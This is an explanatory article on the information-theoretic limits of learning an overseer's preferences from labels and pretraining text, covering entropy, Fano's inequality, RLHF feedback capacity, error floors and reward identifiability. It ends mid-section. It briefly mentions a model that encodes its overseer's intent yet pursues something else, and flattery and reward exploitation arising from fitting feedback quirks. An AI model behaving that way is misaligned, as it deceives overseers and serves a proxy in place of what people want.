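# Information-theoretic limits on learning human preferences from training data

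## What does it mean to learn preferences beyond the training signal?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what someone wants from evidence such as ratings, choices between two options or written instructions. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal as a program. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, sets limits on what any such system can learn, regardless of its size or how long it trains.

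The overseer is the person or group whose preferences the system should learn. The intent, U, is what the overseer wants. Nobody observes U directly, so the theory assigns a probability to each value it might take. The evidence about U consists of labels and unlabelled data. Labels, Y, are the feedback people give on purpose to teach the system, and "training signal" normally means these labels. Unlabelled data, X, are everything else the system learns from, mostly ordinary text that nobody marked as right or wrong. A training procedure turns X and Y into a model.

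A large language model gets both sorts of data, in two stages. In pretraining, developers give a neural network a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next word from the words before it. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is far shorter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained version. The pretraining text is X and the comparisons are Y. A lot of the pretraining text is advice, complaints and reviews, which are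 full of human preferences, but it counts as X because its writers did not produce it to teach this system.

### Bits, entropy and the data processing inequality

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon set aside the meaning of messages and treated each message as a selection from a set of possible ones. When all the possibilities are equally likely, the natural measure of information is the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol. One can study intent the same way, by leaving open what a preference is and asking only how many candidates there are and how far the evidence narrows them down.

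Candidates are rarely equally likely, and entropy covers the general case:

H(U) = Σ p(u) log₂ (1/p(u)),

where the sum runs over every possible intent u. If four intents have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and someone who asks yes-or-no questions about the likeliest intent first will need 1.75 questions on average. The conditional entropy H(U | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the labels. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

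I(U; Y) = H(U) − H(U | Y).

The mutual information between U and Y is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about U. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. A single surprising answer can leave a learner less certain about U, even though uncertainty does not increase on average.

Now suppose that the training data, D, are the only route by which anything about the intent reaches the model. Probability theorists write this as a Markov chain, U → D → model. It means that to anyone who already has D, the model offers no further clue about U. The data processing inequality follows, and Yao Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, proves it in a couple of lines. Split the information that data and model jointly carry about the intent, once in each order:

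I(U; D, model) = I(U; model) + I(U; D | model) = I(U; D) + I(U; model | D).

The last term is zero, because of the assumption about the route. The term I(U; D | model) cannot be negative. Therefore

I(U; model) ≤ I(U; D).

Xie writes, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The architecture, optimiser, random seed and computing budget are all part of that manipulation, so changing them does not move the bound. Processing can, however, preserve all the relevant information. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads holds everything that the full sequence of tosses reveals about the bias, so a learner can forget the order without losing information about it. The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever the model keeps everything the data revealed about U.

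*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) applies the same inequality to assistants that adapt to a user's history: a better model can use more of the information in the history, but cannot add information about the user that the history lacks. The paper gives two cautions about interpreting this upper bound that also apply to intent. First, poor performance does not prove that the data are the limiting factor; showing that requires varying the data while holding the system fixed. Second, mutual information does not measure usefulness, since an action can encode the user's state without benefiting the user. Similarly, a model could fully encode its overseer's intent and still pursue something else. I(U; model) measures how much an ideal observer could learn about that intent from the model, and this information is necessary but far from sufficient for aligned behaviour.

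### Splitting the data, and three readings of "beyond"

The training data of a language model are X and Y together. The chain rule that Xie's proof uses also divides their contribution in two:

I(U; model) ≤ I(U; X, Y) = I(U; X) + I(U; Y | X).

I(U; X) is the information that the unlabelled text contains about the overseer's intent. I(U; Y | X) is the further information that the labels add for a learner that already knows the text.

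That second term can be smaller or larger than I(U; Y), the information the labels carry on their own. It is smaller when the labels repeat what the text already made obvious. For example, a comparison in which the overseer prefers a polite reply to an abusive one adds almost nothing for a learner that has seen how people write about abuse. The term can be larger when the learner needs the text to interpret the labels. Suppose the overseer's only label is a note in a language the learner has never seen, so that any string of symbols could stand for any wish. The note alone carries zero bits about the overseer's preferences, and unrelated text in that language may also carry zero bits about them. Together they can reveal those preferences, because the text lets the learner understand the note. The information a label adds therefore depends on what the learner has read, so the number of labels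 is a poor measure of how much information they provide.

With the split in hand, "learning preferences beyond the training signal" turns out to have three different meanings, and people slide between them.

Learning preferences beyond the training signal can mean learning something about U that was in the text but not in any label. This is the first term of the split, and the mathematics allows it. For example, a system can have evidence from the text that its overseer would not want a dangerous dose recommended, even if she never gave a comparison about medicine.

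Learning preferences beyond the training signal can mean learning what people want rather than what the overseer would say. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models the feedback loop as a chain, U → H → Y, where U is what people want, H is the overseer's judgement of the case, and Y is the feedback she gives. By the data processing inequality, neither step can add information about U. The inequality still allows a model to get closer to U than any single verdict, because the model can combine several verdicts. If an overseer errs at random on one comparison in ten and judges the same pair three times, a model that follows the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, provided the errors are independent. Errors that she makes every time will not average out, but pretraining text may help with those. For example, if she wants correct answers but approves one with a wrong dose because she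 missed the mistake, a pharmacology textbook in the pretraining text contains the information that her verdict lost.

Finally, someone may mean *beyond all the data*, in the sense that the model gains information about U that neither X nor Y carries. Only this reading contradicts the inequality.

Much of the disagreement over informational limits depends on what each author counts as the training signal. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) derives a lower bound on the error of any system that learns only from people, and it counts curated text as well as labels and rankings as human signals. The bound assumes that nothing else supplies information about the target, and the preprint acknowledges that running code or retrieving documents can reduce or remove it. Its general theorem proves less than the abstract suggests, because it assumes that the best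 fit to the human signal misses the target by a positive amount. The data processing step in the theorem is standard and sound, but it supports a ceiling set by all the evidence, which is a much weaker claim than a ceiling set by the labels.

### Where inductive bias comes in

Any finite set of comparisons fits countless accounts of what the overseer wants, so a learner needs some basis other than the data for choosing one. That basis is its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins start their survey of the subject from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. This includes a network's architecture and the way an algorithm searches for the network's parameters.

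*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measures how much inductive bias a task requires beyond its training data. The measure is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis drawn at random from a stated collection, such as all the models that fit the training set, also does well on new cases. If one in 1,024 of the models that fit the data generalises, the task requires 10 bits of bias on top of the data. More examples rule out more of the wrong hypotheses, so the task then requires less bias, as *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) explains. The figure depends heavily on the starting collection. The same image task requires less bias when the candidates are all convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture, than when they are neural networks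 of any kind. Boopathy and colleagues found that neural networks supply a great deal of bias compared with other flexible model classes, but they studied tasks such as image classification, not human preferences.

Inductive bias and the information in the data are both measured in bits, but 10 bits of bias cannot make up for 10 bits that the data lack, so bias does not let the model exceed the bound set by the inequality. If engineers fix the architecture before they know anything about this overseer, the bias is the same whatever U is, so it carries no information about U. If they choose the architecture because of what they know about her, information about U also reaches the model through their choices. The chain U → (X, Y) → model then no longer holds, and their choices belong with the other evidence on the right-hand side of the inequality. Bias changes how much evidence the learner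 needs to reach a particular answer. A learner that gives the true intent u a starting probability p(u) needs log₂(1/p(u)) bits of evidence to become certain of it, and a bias that gives u a high probability makes that number small.

### Eight intents

For example, suppose an overseer wants a system that summarises reports, but three choices are open: whether summaries should be short or long, whether they should include figures, and whether quotations from Finnish reports should be translated or left in Finnish. These choices give eight possible intents. If all eight are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. *InfoPO* (2026), a training method for agents that serve users, similarly models a hidden intent as a uniform choice among M options.

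Suppose an overseer has one of eight equally likely intents for how reports should be summarized. She does not read Finnish, and she gives feedback by choosing between two summaries of English reports. She picks a short summary over a long one, which leaves four possible intents, and then picks one with figures over one without, which leaves two. The remaining two differ only in how a summary should treat Finnish quotations, so they imply the same choice on every comparison she can make. Her labels can therefore supply only 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify her intent, however many comparisons she makes.

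After her first answer, two bits are still missing, and entropy does not distinguish between them. The bit about figures is missing because nobody has asked about it yet, so more labels can supply it. Until they do, the learner must make mistakes at a rate no lower than the minimum given by Fano's inequality. The bit about intent is missing because both of its values produce the same labels, so no number of labels of that kind can supply it. This is non-identifiability, which Rodriguez Dominguez defines generally as two values of the target giving the human signal the same probability distribution. To find out which limit applies, one has to check which possibilities the available questions can separate.

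Other kinds of evidence can close the gap. A bilingual colleague could help her compare two summaries of a Finnish report. Or the pretraining text might include an old message in which she complains about untranslated quotations. Then I(U; X) = 1 bit and I(U; Y | X) = 2 bits, for a total of 3 bits. Semi-supervised learning uses clues like these by combining a few labels with a lot of unlabelled data.

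A second learner starts with a bias. It assigns probability 1/2 to the intent that happens to be true and spreads the other half evenly over the seven rivals. It needs log₂ 2 = 1 bit to identify the true intent, while the unbiased learner needs 3. (Its starting entropy is higher, about 2.4 bits, because entropy averages over all eight intents, not just the true one.) The same answers affect the two learners as follows.

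| Feedback so far | Intents left | Probability of the true intent, no bias | Probability of the true intent, helpful bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Prefers figures | 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 more English comparisons | 2 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The biased learner is right about Finnish quotations without any evidence about them, but its bias gives it no advantage when averaged over the eight possible intents. If the bias stays fixed and each intent is the true one in turn, the learner ends with probability 0.875 on the truth when the bias favours the true intent, and 0.125 when the true intent differs from the favoured one only over Finnish. In the other six cases it ends with 0.5, because the overseer's answers eliminate the favoured intent and leave two equally probable ones. The average is 0.5, the same as for the unbiased learner.

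Comparisons can correct a learner's mistaken initial bias under one kind of limit but not the other. If the learner had initially favoured long summaries, one comparison would have corrected it. A wrong bias about Finnish quotations would have persisted, because every comparison the overseer could make would have matched the learner's predictions.

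## How much can feedback reveal, and what error does a shortage force?

The overseer in the summaries example never made a mistake, so each comparison that split the remaining intents evenly gave one bit of information. No comparison between two options can give more, because it has only two possible outcomes, so its entropy is at most 1 bit. Most comparisons give less, either because the learner could already predict the answer or because people make errors.

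Errors cost more than one might expect. Suppose the overseer picks the option she really prefers with probability p, and slips equally often in either direction. The channel capacity of her verdict (the most information that one use of a noisy channel can carry) is then

C = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The function h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Here it measures the uncertainty about whether the overseer made a mistake, which is subtracted from the 1 bit that an error-free comparison could supply. An overseer who is right 90% of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits per comparison. One who is right 75% of the time supplies at most about 0.19 bits, so a hundred comparisons supply at most 19 bits. One who is right 50% of the time supplies no information.

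### How reliable the labels are

Nobody can observe p directly, because that would require already knowing the intent, so researchers measure how often two people agree instead. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

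The rate at which labellers agree differs from the rate at which each is right. If two labellers are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under that assumption, 72.6% agreement implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, so a comparison carries up to 0.36 bits. Using the agreement rate as the accuracy would give less than half of that.

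*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) allows a rough check of the independence assumption. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers are all equally accurate and err independently, 72% agreement for single labellers implies 78% for the majority vote. Much of the disagreement in that dataset therefore behaves like noise that averages out.

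The check cannot detect errors that everyone shares. If all the labellers and researchers favour confident prose over correct prose, the formula counts their agreement as accuracy. *TaP* (2025), which tested language models as substitutes for human annotators, found that agreement among humans was nearly 80% on a sample of 300 prompts, while the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The models' higher agreement is more likely to come from shared tendencies than from a more accurate picture of human preferences.

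Not all disagreement is error, since two people may want different things. Asking the same person twice removes this source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When the original preference had been slight, they did so in only 17 of 29 cases. These samples are small, and 17 of 29 is compatible with coin-tossing. Participants could also answer "about the same", which makes the figures hard to convert into bits. Still, the results suggest that slight preferences carry very little information, and the paper's tests of models excluded them.

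The effect of label noise depends on what the labels are used to estimate. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts who labelled the same pairs of answers. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual items, yet their majority labels produced identical rankings of six models. Six models have only 720 possible rankings, so identifying the right one requires at most 9.5 bits of information, and the dataset contains over 10,000 comparisons. Ten models have about 3.6 million possible rankings, or 21.8 bits, and the differences between neighbouring models tend to be smaller. In the paper's analysis, the same kind of disagreement changed a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86.

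### Ratings, rankings, demonstrations and instructions

A comparison is a narrow way to communicate, and other kinds of feedback have higher ceilings.

| Feedback | Ceiling | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 1 bit | Slips and predictable verdicts |
| Choice among four answers | 2 bits | The same |
| Rating on a five-point scale | 2.3 bits | Differences in how people use the scale |
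| Full ranking of seven answers | 12.3 bits | Slips, and the difficulty of comparing many items |
| Demonstration of 200 tokens | Roughly 200 bits | Most of them concern wording and facts |

The information in a choice, rating or ranking is at most the logarithm of the number of possible responses, and real feedback falls well short of that limit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that, on four-way choices, its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other.

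Some of the information in a rating is about the rater. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave an extreme score 10% of the time and another 81%. The annotators' rankings were more alike when they made pairwise choices. But ratings can reveal that both answers are bad, which a forced choice between them cannot.

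Demonstrations and written instructions are text, so the limit on how much information they can provide grows with their length. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit per token (a word or part of a word). This figure is a language model's average prediction loss on its first pass through the text, so it excludes what the model could already predict. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits. Even at 1 bit per token, a 200-token demonstration has about the same limit as a thousand comparisons by an overseer who is right 75% of the time.

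However, very few of those 200 bits need to be about the overseer's intent, since an example summary of a fisheries report is mostly about fisheries. An instruction comes closer to the ceiling because its writer chose the words to convey a wish. If the learner already understands English, "Keep it short, include the figures and translate any Finnish" identifies which of the eight intents in the earlier example the overseer has. It even settles the difference that no comparison of English summaries could reveal.

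### One number per episode

Reinforcement learning conveys even less information. A model writes an answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, and receives one score at the end. Thinking Machines argues that such an episode can teach the model only a small, fixed number of bits about what the score rewards, regardless of the answer's length.

The argument applies to policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. The update after each episode is a direction of change that would make the answer just given more likely, multiplied by the advantage, a single number for how much better the answer scored than expected. Given everything that happened earlier in training, the direction depends on the model and its answer but not on the unknown reward function, so the update reveals information about the reward function only through the advantage. By the data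 processing inequality, this information cannot exceed the entropy of the advantage, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B values. For a pass-or-fail score, the limit is about 1 bit.

In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. This estimate helps explain why low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, matched full fine-tuning with only 3 million parameters. However, LoRA's matching result is weak evidence for the estimate. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites from earlier work, 3 million parameters could hold 6 million bits, so the experiment would probably have come out the same if each attempt had supplied 10 bits, or 3.2 million in total.

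The figure is also an upper limit, and many episodes provide less. A model that always fails learns nothing from failing again. If it passes once in a thousand attempts, the average attempt provides only about 0.011 bits. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site similarly argues that reinforcement learning provides far less information per sample than supervised learning for most of training. Thinking Machines add that the limit does not apply to all reinforcement learning, since a method that also learns to predict its observations could extract more from each episode.

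The mathematics problems had known answers, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback the score comes from a reward model, which imposes a second limit. Running more episodes against the reward model helps the model being trained use the information in the human comparisons, but adds no new information about the overseer. If developers fit a reward model to 50,000 comparisons and run 5 million episodes against it, the episodes can add at most 50,000 bits about the overseer, one per comparison, to what the pretrained model already contained. At 0.36 bits per comparison, the total is about 18,000 bits.

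### How error falls as labels accumulate

The number of bits in the feedback limits what it can reveal, but an engineer also wants to know how many comparisons are enough. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) answers this question for a simplified reward model. It describes each reply by d known numerical features and assumes that the overseer's true score for a reply is a weighted sum of them. She chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking the first reply over the second is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the first score minus the second. If the better reply scores 1.1 higher, she picks it about 75% of the time.

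The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make her recorded answers most probable. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons for the same error. Here "error" means the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted score gap, over the pairs that the overseer compared. If none of those pairs differ in a feature, the estimate of that feature's weight can be arbitrarily wrong while the error is zero.

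An optimiser will find such mistakes, because it searches for the reply with the highest estimated score. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible actions in which a system that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, for every n above 1. A pessimistic method addresses this by considering all the weights reasonably compatible with the data and choosing the behaviour whose worst score among them is highest. This avoids actions that seldom appear in the comparisons. The true reward then falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to √(d/n), if the comparisons cover the features of the best behaviour. No method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. The result gives a theoretical reason for the penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained version.

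The constant grows roughly exponentially with the largest score a reply can have. If one reply is vastly better than another, the overseer picks it every time, and a hundred identical answers show that the gap is large but not how large. If she picks the better reply only 75% of the time, her inconsistency lets the learner estimate the size of the gap as well as its sign, whereas the formula 1 − h(p) measures only the information about the sign.

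If the overseer ranks several replies at once, developers often split her ranking into pairs. A ranking of seven replies becomes 21 comparisons, but these are not independent, since the whole ranking carries at most 12.3 bits. Zhu and colleagues show that, for large datasets, fitting the ranking directly is more efficient than splitting it.

These results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In practice, developers usually train the features too, and nobody knows whether the overseer's preferences fit this form. If they do, the rate measures how quickly more labels reduce the error caused by having too few.

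### Fano's inequality

Zhu and colleagues assume a particular model of the overseer, but Fano's inequality turns any shortage of bits into a minimum error rate without needing one. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as arguably the most versatile and widespread tool for showing that no algorithm can do a given job.

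Take M equally likely intents. The learner sees the data D and names one intent, Û. Let E be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let Pₑ be the probability that it is wrong. Now ask how uncertain someone who knows only the guess would be about E and U together. The chain rule allows two ways of adding this up:

H(U | Û) + H(E | U, Û) = H(E | Û) + H(U | E, Û).

The second term on the left is zero, because the intent and the guess determine whether the guess is right. On the right, H(E | Û) is at most h(Pₑ). The last term is at most Pₑ log₂(M − 1), since a correct guess leaves no uncertainty about U and a wrong one leaves M − 1 candidates.

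The guess also comes from the data, so it cannot leave less uncertainty about the intent than the data do. That makes H(U | Û) at least log₂ M − I(U; D). Therefore

log₂ M − I(U; D) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1).

The missing bits are on the left. To get a simpler formula, replace h(Pₑ) by its largest value, 1, and M − 1 by M:

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(U; D) + 1)/log₂ M.

In the eight-intent example, the overseer's first answer supplied 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the intent. Fano's inequality in its simple form then gives a lower bound on the error of 1 − 2/3, or about 33%. The learner's actual error is 75%, because four equally likely intents remain. The bound is lower because it has to hold for every kind of data that carries 1 bit on average, including data that sometimes identify the intent and sometimes reveal nothing. Fano's inequality can therefore prove that a learner must sometimes fail, but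 a learner with enough information to satisfy the bound may still fail.

### Cao's floor

Two single-author preprints, Cao's *The Alignment Bottleneck* and Rodriguez Dominguez's *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, apply this kind of reasoning to human feedback and conclude that such feedback imposes a limit that more data cannot remove. Cao's paper uses the chain from what people want (U) to the overseer's judgement (H) to the feedback she gives (Y).

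Cao assigns a capacity to each link in the chain. Cognitive capacity is the most information the judgement can carry about what people want, in a given context S that everyone can see, such as the request under discussion. Articulation capacity is the most information the feedback can carry about the judgement. The smaller of the two capacities limits the whole chain, and the average of that smaller capacity over contexts is the total capacity, C.

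To turn capacity into error, Cao takes a set of M intents, each with an action that suits it. The suitable action has a loss of at most ε, and any action that fails to match the intent has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If the intents are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

with C in bits, and with zero in place of any negative value.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible intents, the capacity is 3 bits, and the loss is 0 for the right action and 1 for any other (0-1 loss), so ε = 0 and Δ = 1. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, the floor is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, which means the learner must be wrong at least 60% of the time. Feedback that names the right intent about 40% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise carries 3 bits and nearly reaches the floor. If the overseer instead names only which of eight categories contains the right intent, with 128 intents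 in each, her label also carries 3 bits, but the learner is wrong more than 99% of the time.

An approximate guess of the intent may be enough. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to this case. If any guess is close enough to 16 of the 1,024 intents, the learner in effect has to distinguish 64 groups, which takes 6 bits. The lower bound on the error probability then falls from 0.6 to 1 − 4/6, or one third.

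### Would more labels lower it?

Cao's lower bound on risk does not depend on the number of labels, and Cao concludes that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". This follows from the problem setup. Each piece of feedback comes with a new target, which the learner has to decode from only that feedback and its context, so a thousand labels relate to a thousand different targets.

For some problems that is the right description. If U is what a user wants from one particular request and Y is the wording of the request, then other users' requests cannot reveal what this user left out, except by showing what people usually mean. But an overseer's preferences mostly last from one label to the next. If U stays the same and she makes independent errors, m labels can carry up to m × C bits about it. In the example, the floor becomes

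1 − (3m + 1)/10.

With one label it is 0.6, with two it is 0.3, and with three it is zero.

A learner can still make errors when the lower bound on its error falls to zero. Three labels carry at most 9 of the 10 bits needed, and the sharper form of Fano's inequality still requires an error rate of at least about 6.5%. A fourth label raises the limit to 12 bits, so the number of bits no longer rules out perfect performance. The labels also have to provide different information, because four copies of the same 3 bits provide only 3 bits in total.

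Cao's conclusion still holds in one important case, when the overseer forms a single mistaken judgement of what she wants and then labels a thousand examples consistently with it. The chain is then U → H → (Y₁, …, Yₘ), with only one H, so all the labels together cannot carry more information about U than H does. It therefore matters a lot whether she makes new errors with each label, and we can't determine that from the capacity of a single label.

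### The upper bound

Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory that bounds how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data. One fixes a probability distribution over models, Q, before seeing the data. Training turns it into another distribution, P. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far training moved it, here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

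average loss on new cases ≤ average training loss + √((KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

This standard result is useful when the divergence grows more slowly than the number of examples, m, because the term under the square root then shrinks.

Cao's new step is to bound the divergence by capacity. The average of KL(P‖Q) is at most m × C plus some further terms, none of them negative. One of these covers what the context already reveals about the target, and another covers what the model memorises about the particular sample. Substitute the leading term alone, and m cancels:

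√(m × C/(2m)) = √(C/2).

With the substitution, the bound no longer shrinks as data accumulate. Because the loss can never exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing once C reaches 2 nats (about 2.9 bits), even if the training loss is zero. The worked example, with a capacity of 3 bits, is already past that point. A version of the bound that holds with high probability, and not just on average, also divides C by a small number, which makes it even looser.

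The original PAC-Bayes bound still holds with the actual divergence, but m × C greatly overestimates how far training moves a model. It also creates a problem for the claim about labels, because the ceiling lets useful information grow in proportion to the number of labels, while the floor keeps it at the value for one label.

Cao acknowledges that the floor and the ceiling describe the same quantity only if the data come from the same mixture of intents and the training loss is the true loss averaged over the possible values of U, given the feedback. Computing that loss requires knowing how feedback relates to intent, which is most of what the learner is trying to find out. Cao also suggests that flattery and the exploitation of flawed rewards appear when a model has learned all it can about U from the feedback and keeps fitting the feedback's quirks. This explanation is plausible but doesn't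 depend on either bound.

### Rodriguez Dominguez's floor

Rodriguez Dominguez derives a lower bound on error from rate-distortion theory, which handles partial errors better than a list of separate intents. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits needed to describe a target with an average error of D. For independent yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers, R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per question. Describing the answers with a 25% error rate therefore takes 0.19 bits per question, the same amount that an overseer who is right 75% of the time provides with each verdict. If the questions are unrelated and each gets one such verdict, no learner can be right more than 75% of the time.

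In general, let the human signal carry C bits about the target. By the data processing inequality the trained model has no more than C bits about it, and a model with an average error of D needs at least R(D). So

R(D) ≤ C, and the error is at least the D at which R(D) = C.

The size of C raises the same question as in Cao's case, because the preprint keeps C fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity. If the questions put to annotators are related, as they are when one set of preferences governs them all, each label also gives information about the other questions, and noise alone should cause no permanent error. When labels scatter evenly around the truth and the learner minimises squared error, the best fit to unlimited labels is their average, which is the truth. Rodriguez Dominguez nevertheless lists annotation noise as a component of the permanent error.

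The general theorem states that a perfectly trained model's error is at least some positive amount γ. It assumes that all information about the target passes through humans, and that the best fit to their signal misses the target by γ. The second assumption nearly contains the conclusion. Real feedback may well have such a gap, but that is an empirical question.

A further theorem, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, is meant to derive the gap, but it is false as stated. According to the theorem, if the bias in human approval varies from one behaviour to another, the behaviour people approve of most must be worse than the best one. An overseer who sees every difference in quality as twice its true size is a counterexample, because her bias varies with the behaviour but she still ranks the best one first.

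The preprint's experiments do not fill the gap. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of replies labeled with human preferences and tested them on 300 more, with three random seeds. He then combined each reward model's scores with a small language model's and measured how often the combined score was higher for the reply people preferred.

| Reward model | Accuracy with human labels only (95% interval) | Accuracy with the best mixture (95% interval) |
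|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 39.9% (37.7% to 42.1%) | 45.8% (42.7% to 48.9%) |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.3% (42.7% to 43.9%) | 44.0% (39.7% to 48.3%) |
| RoBERTa-base | 44.1% (42.3% to 45.9%) | 46.5% (44.4% to 48.6%) |

Every accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing. A shortage of information cannot explain this, because a learner with no information can still guess and be right half the time. A model that is right 39.9% of the time would be right 60.1% of the time if its answers were reversed. Results below chance point to a fault in the set-up, such as a sign error or a mismatch between training and test data. The 95% intervals also overlap for two of the three models, and "best mixture" means the best of several mixing weights, which biases the comparison in the mixture's favor.

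Larger training sets show no error floor either. With human labels alone, RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 34.9% at 2,000 pairs to 45.7% at 16,000, and it was still rising. Rodriguez Dominguez writes that the mixture matched or exceeded human labels at every size, but at 8,000 pairs human labels alone did slightly better for all three models.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human-only score picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time, which is above chance. Accuracy rose to 100% as the weight shifted to a second score, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the 100% follows from that score's definition. The experiment confirms that access to the correct answers improves accuracy, but it does not show how much error human feedback would force on a system without those answers.

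## Which differences in intent can no amount of feedback reveal?

Unlimited feedback removes the errors that come from having too few labels. In the best case, a learner with unlimited feedback also knows exactly how the overseer turns her wishes into answers, including how often she makes mistakes, though nobody knows this about real people. The learner then knows the probability of each answer to every question the overseer could be asked.

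With unlimited feedback, the only remaining obstacle is non-identifiability, as with the Finnish quotations. Two intents belong to the same class if each possible answer is equally likely under both. The feedback reveals which class contains the overseer's intent, but not which intent in that class the overseer has.

Some of the missing information does no harm. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider feedback good enough for a task if all the reward functions that fit the feedback lead to the same result on that task.

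### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers usually represent intent as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Adding the same number to the return of every episode does not change which behaviour is best. Adding a number to the reward at every step can change it by favouring longer episodes. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the best behaviour, but in fine-tuning, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

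Potential shaping can change the rewards much more drastically. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each state's potential is added to the return when the system arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and after discounting the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, so the return falls by Φ(start) whatever the system does, and the best behaviour stays the same.

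For example, suppose a task has three states, Start, Draft and Done, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From Start, an agent can finish a report immediately for 4 points, or write a draft for no points and then finish it for 10. The potential Φ is 10 at Draft and zero at the other two states.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start → Draft | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Draft → Done | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
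| Start → Done | 4 | 4 |

The original reward is for the finished report, and the shaped reward is for the draft. Under both, the route through the draft has a return of 9 and the direct route a return of 4, so no comparison of whole episodes can distinguish the two rewards. Comparing single steps can distinguish them if the overseer judges each step alone and does not credit the draft for the report it could become. If she then says that finishing a draft is worth more than writing one, she rules out the shaped reward.

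### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues prove results like this for many kinds of feedback, assuming an unlimited supply. In the table, "noisy" means that the overseer makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, following the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column covers a system that works in the environment where it learned the reward.

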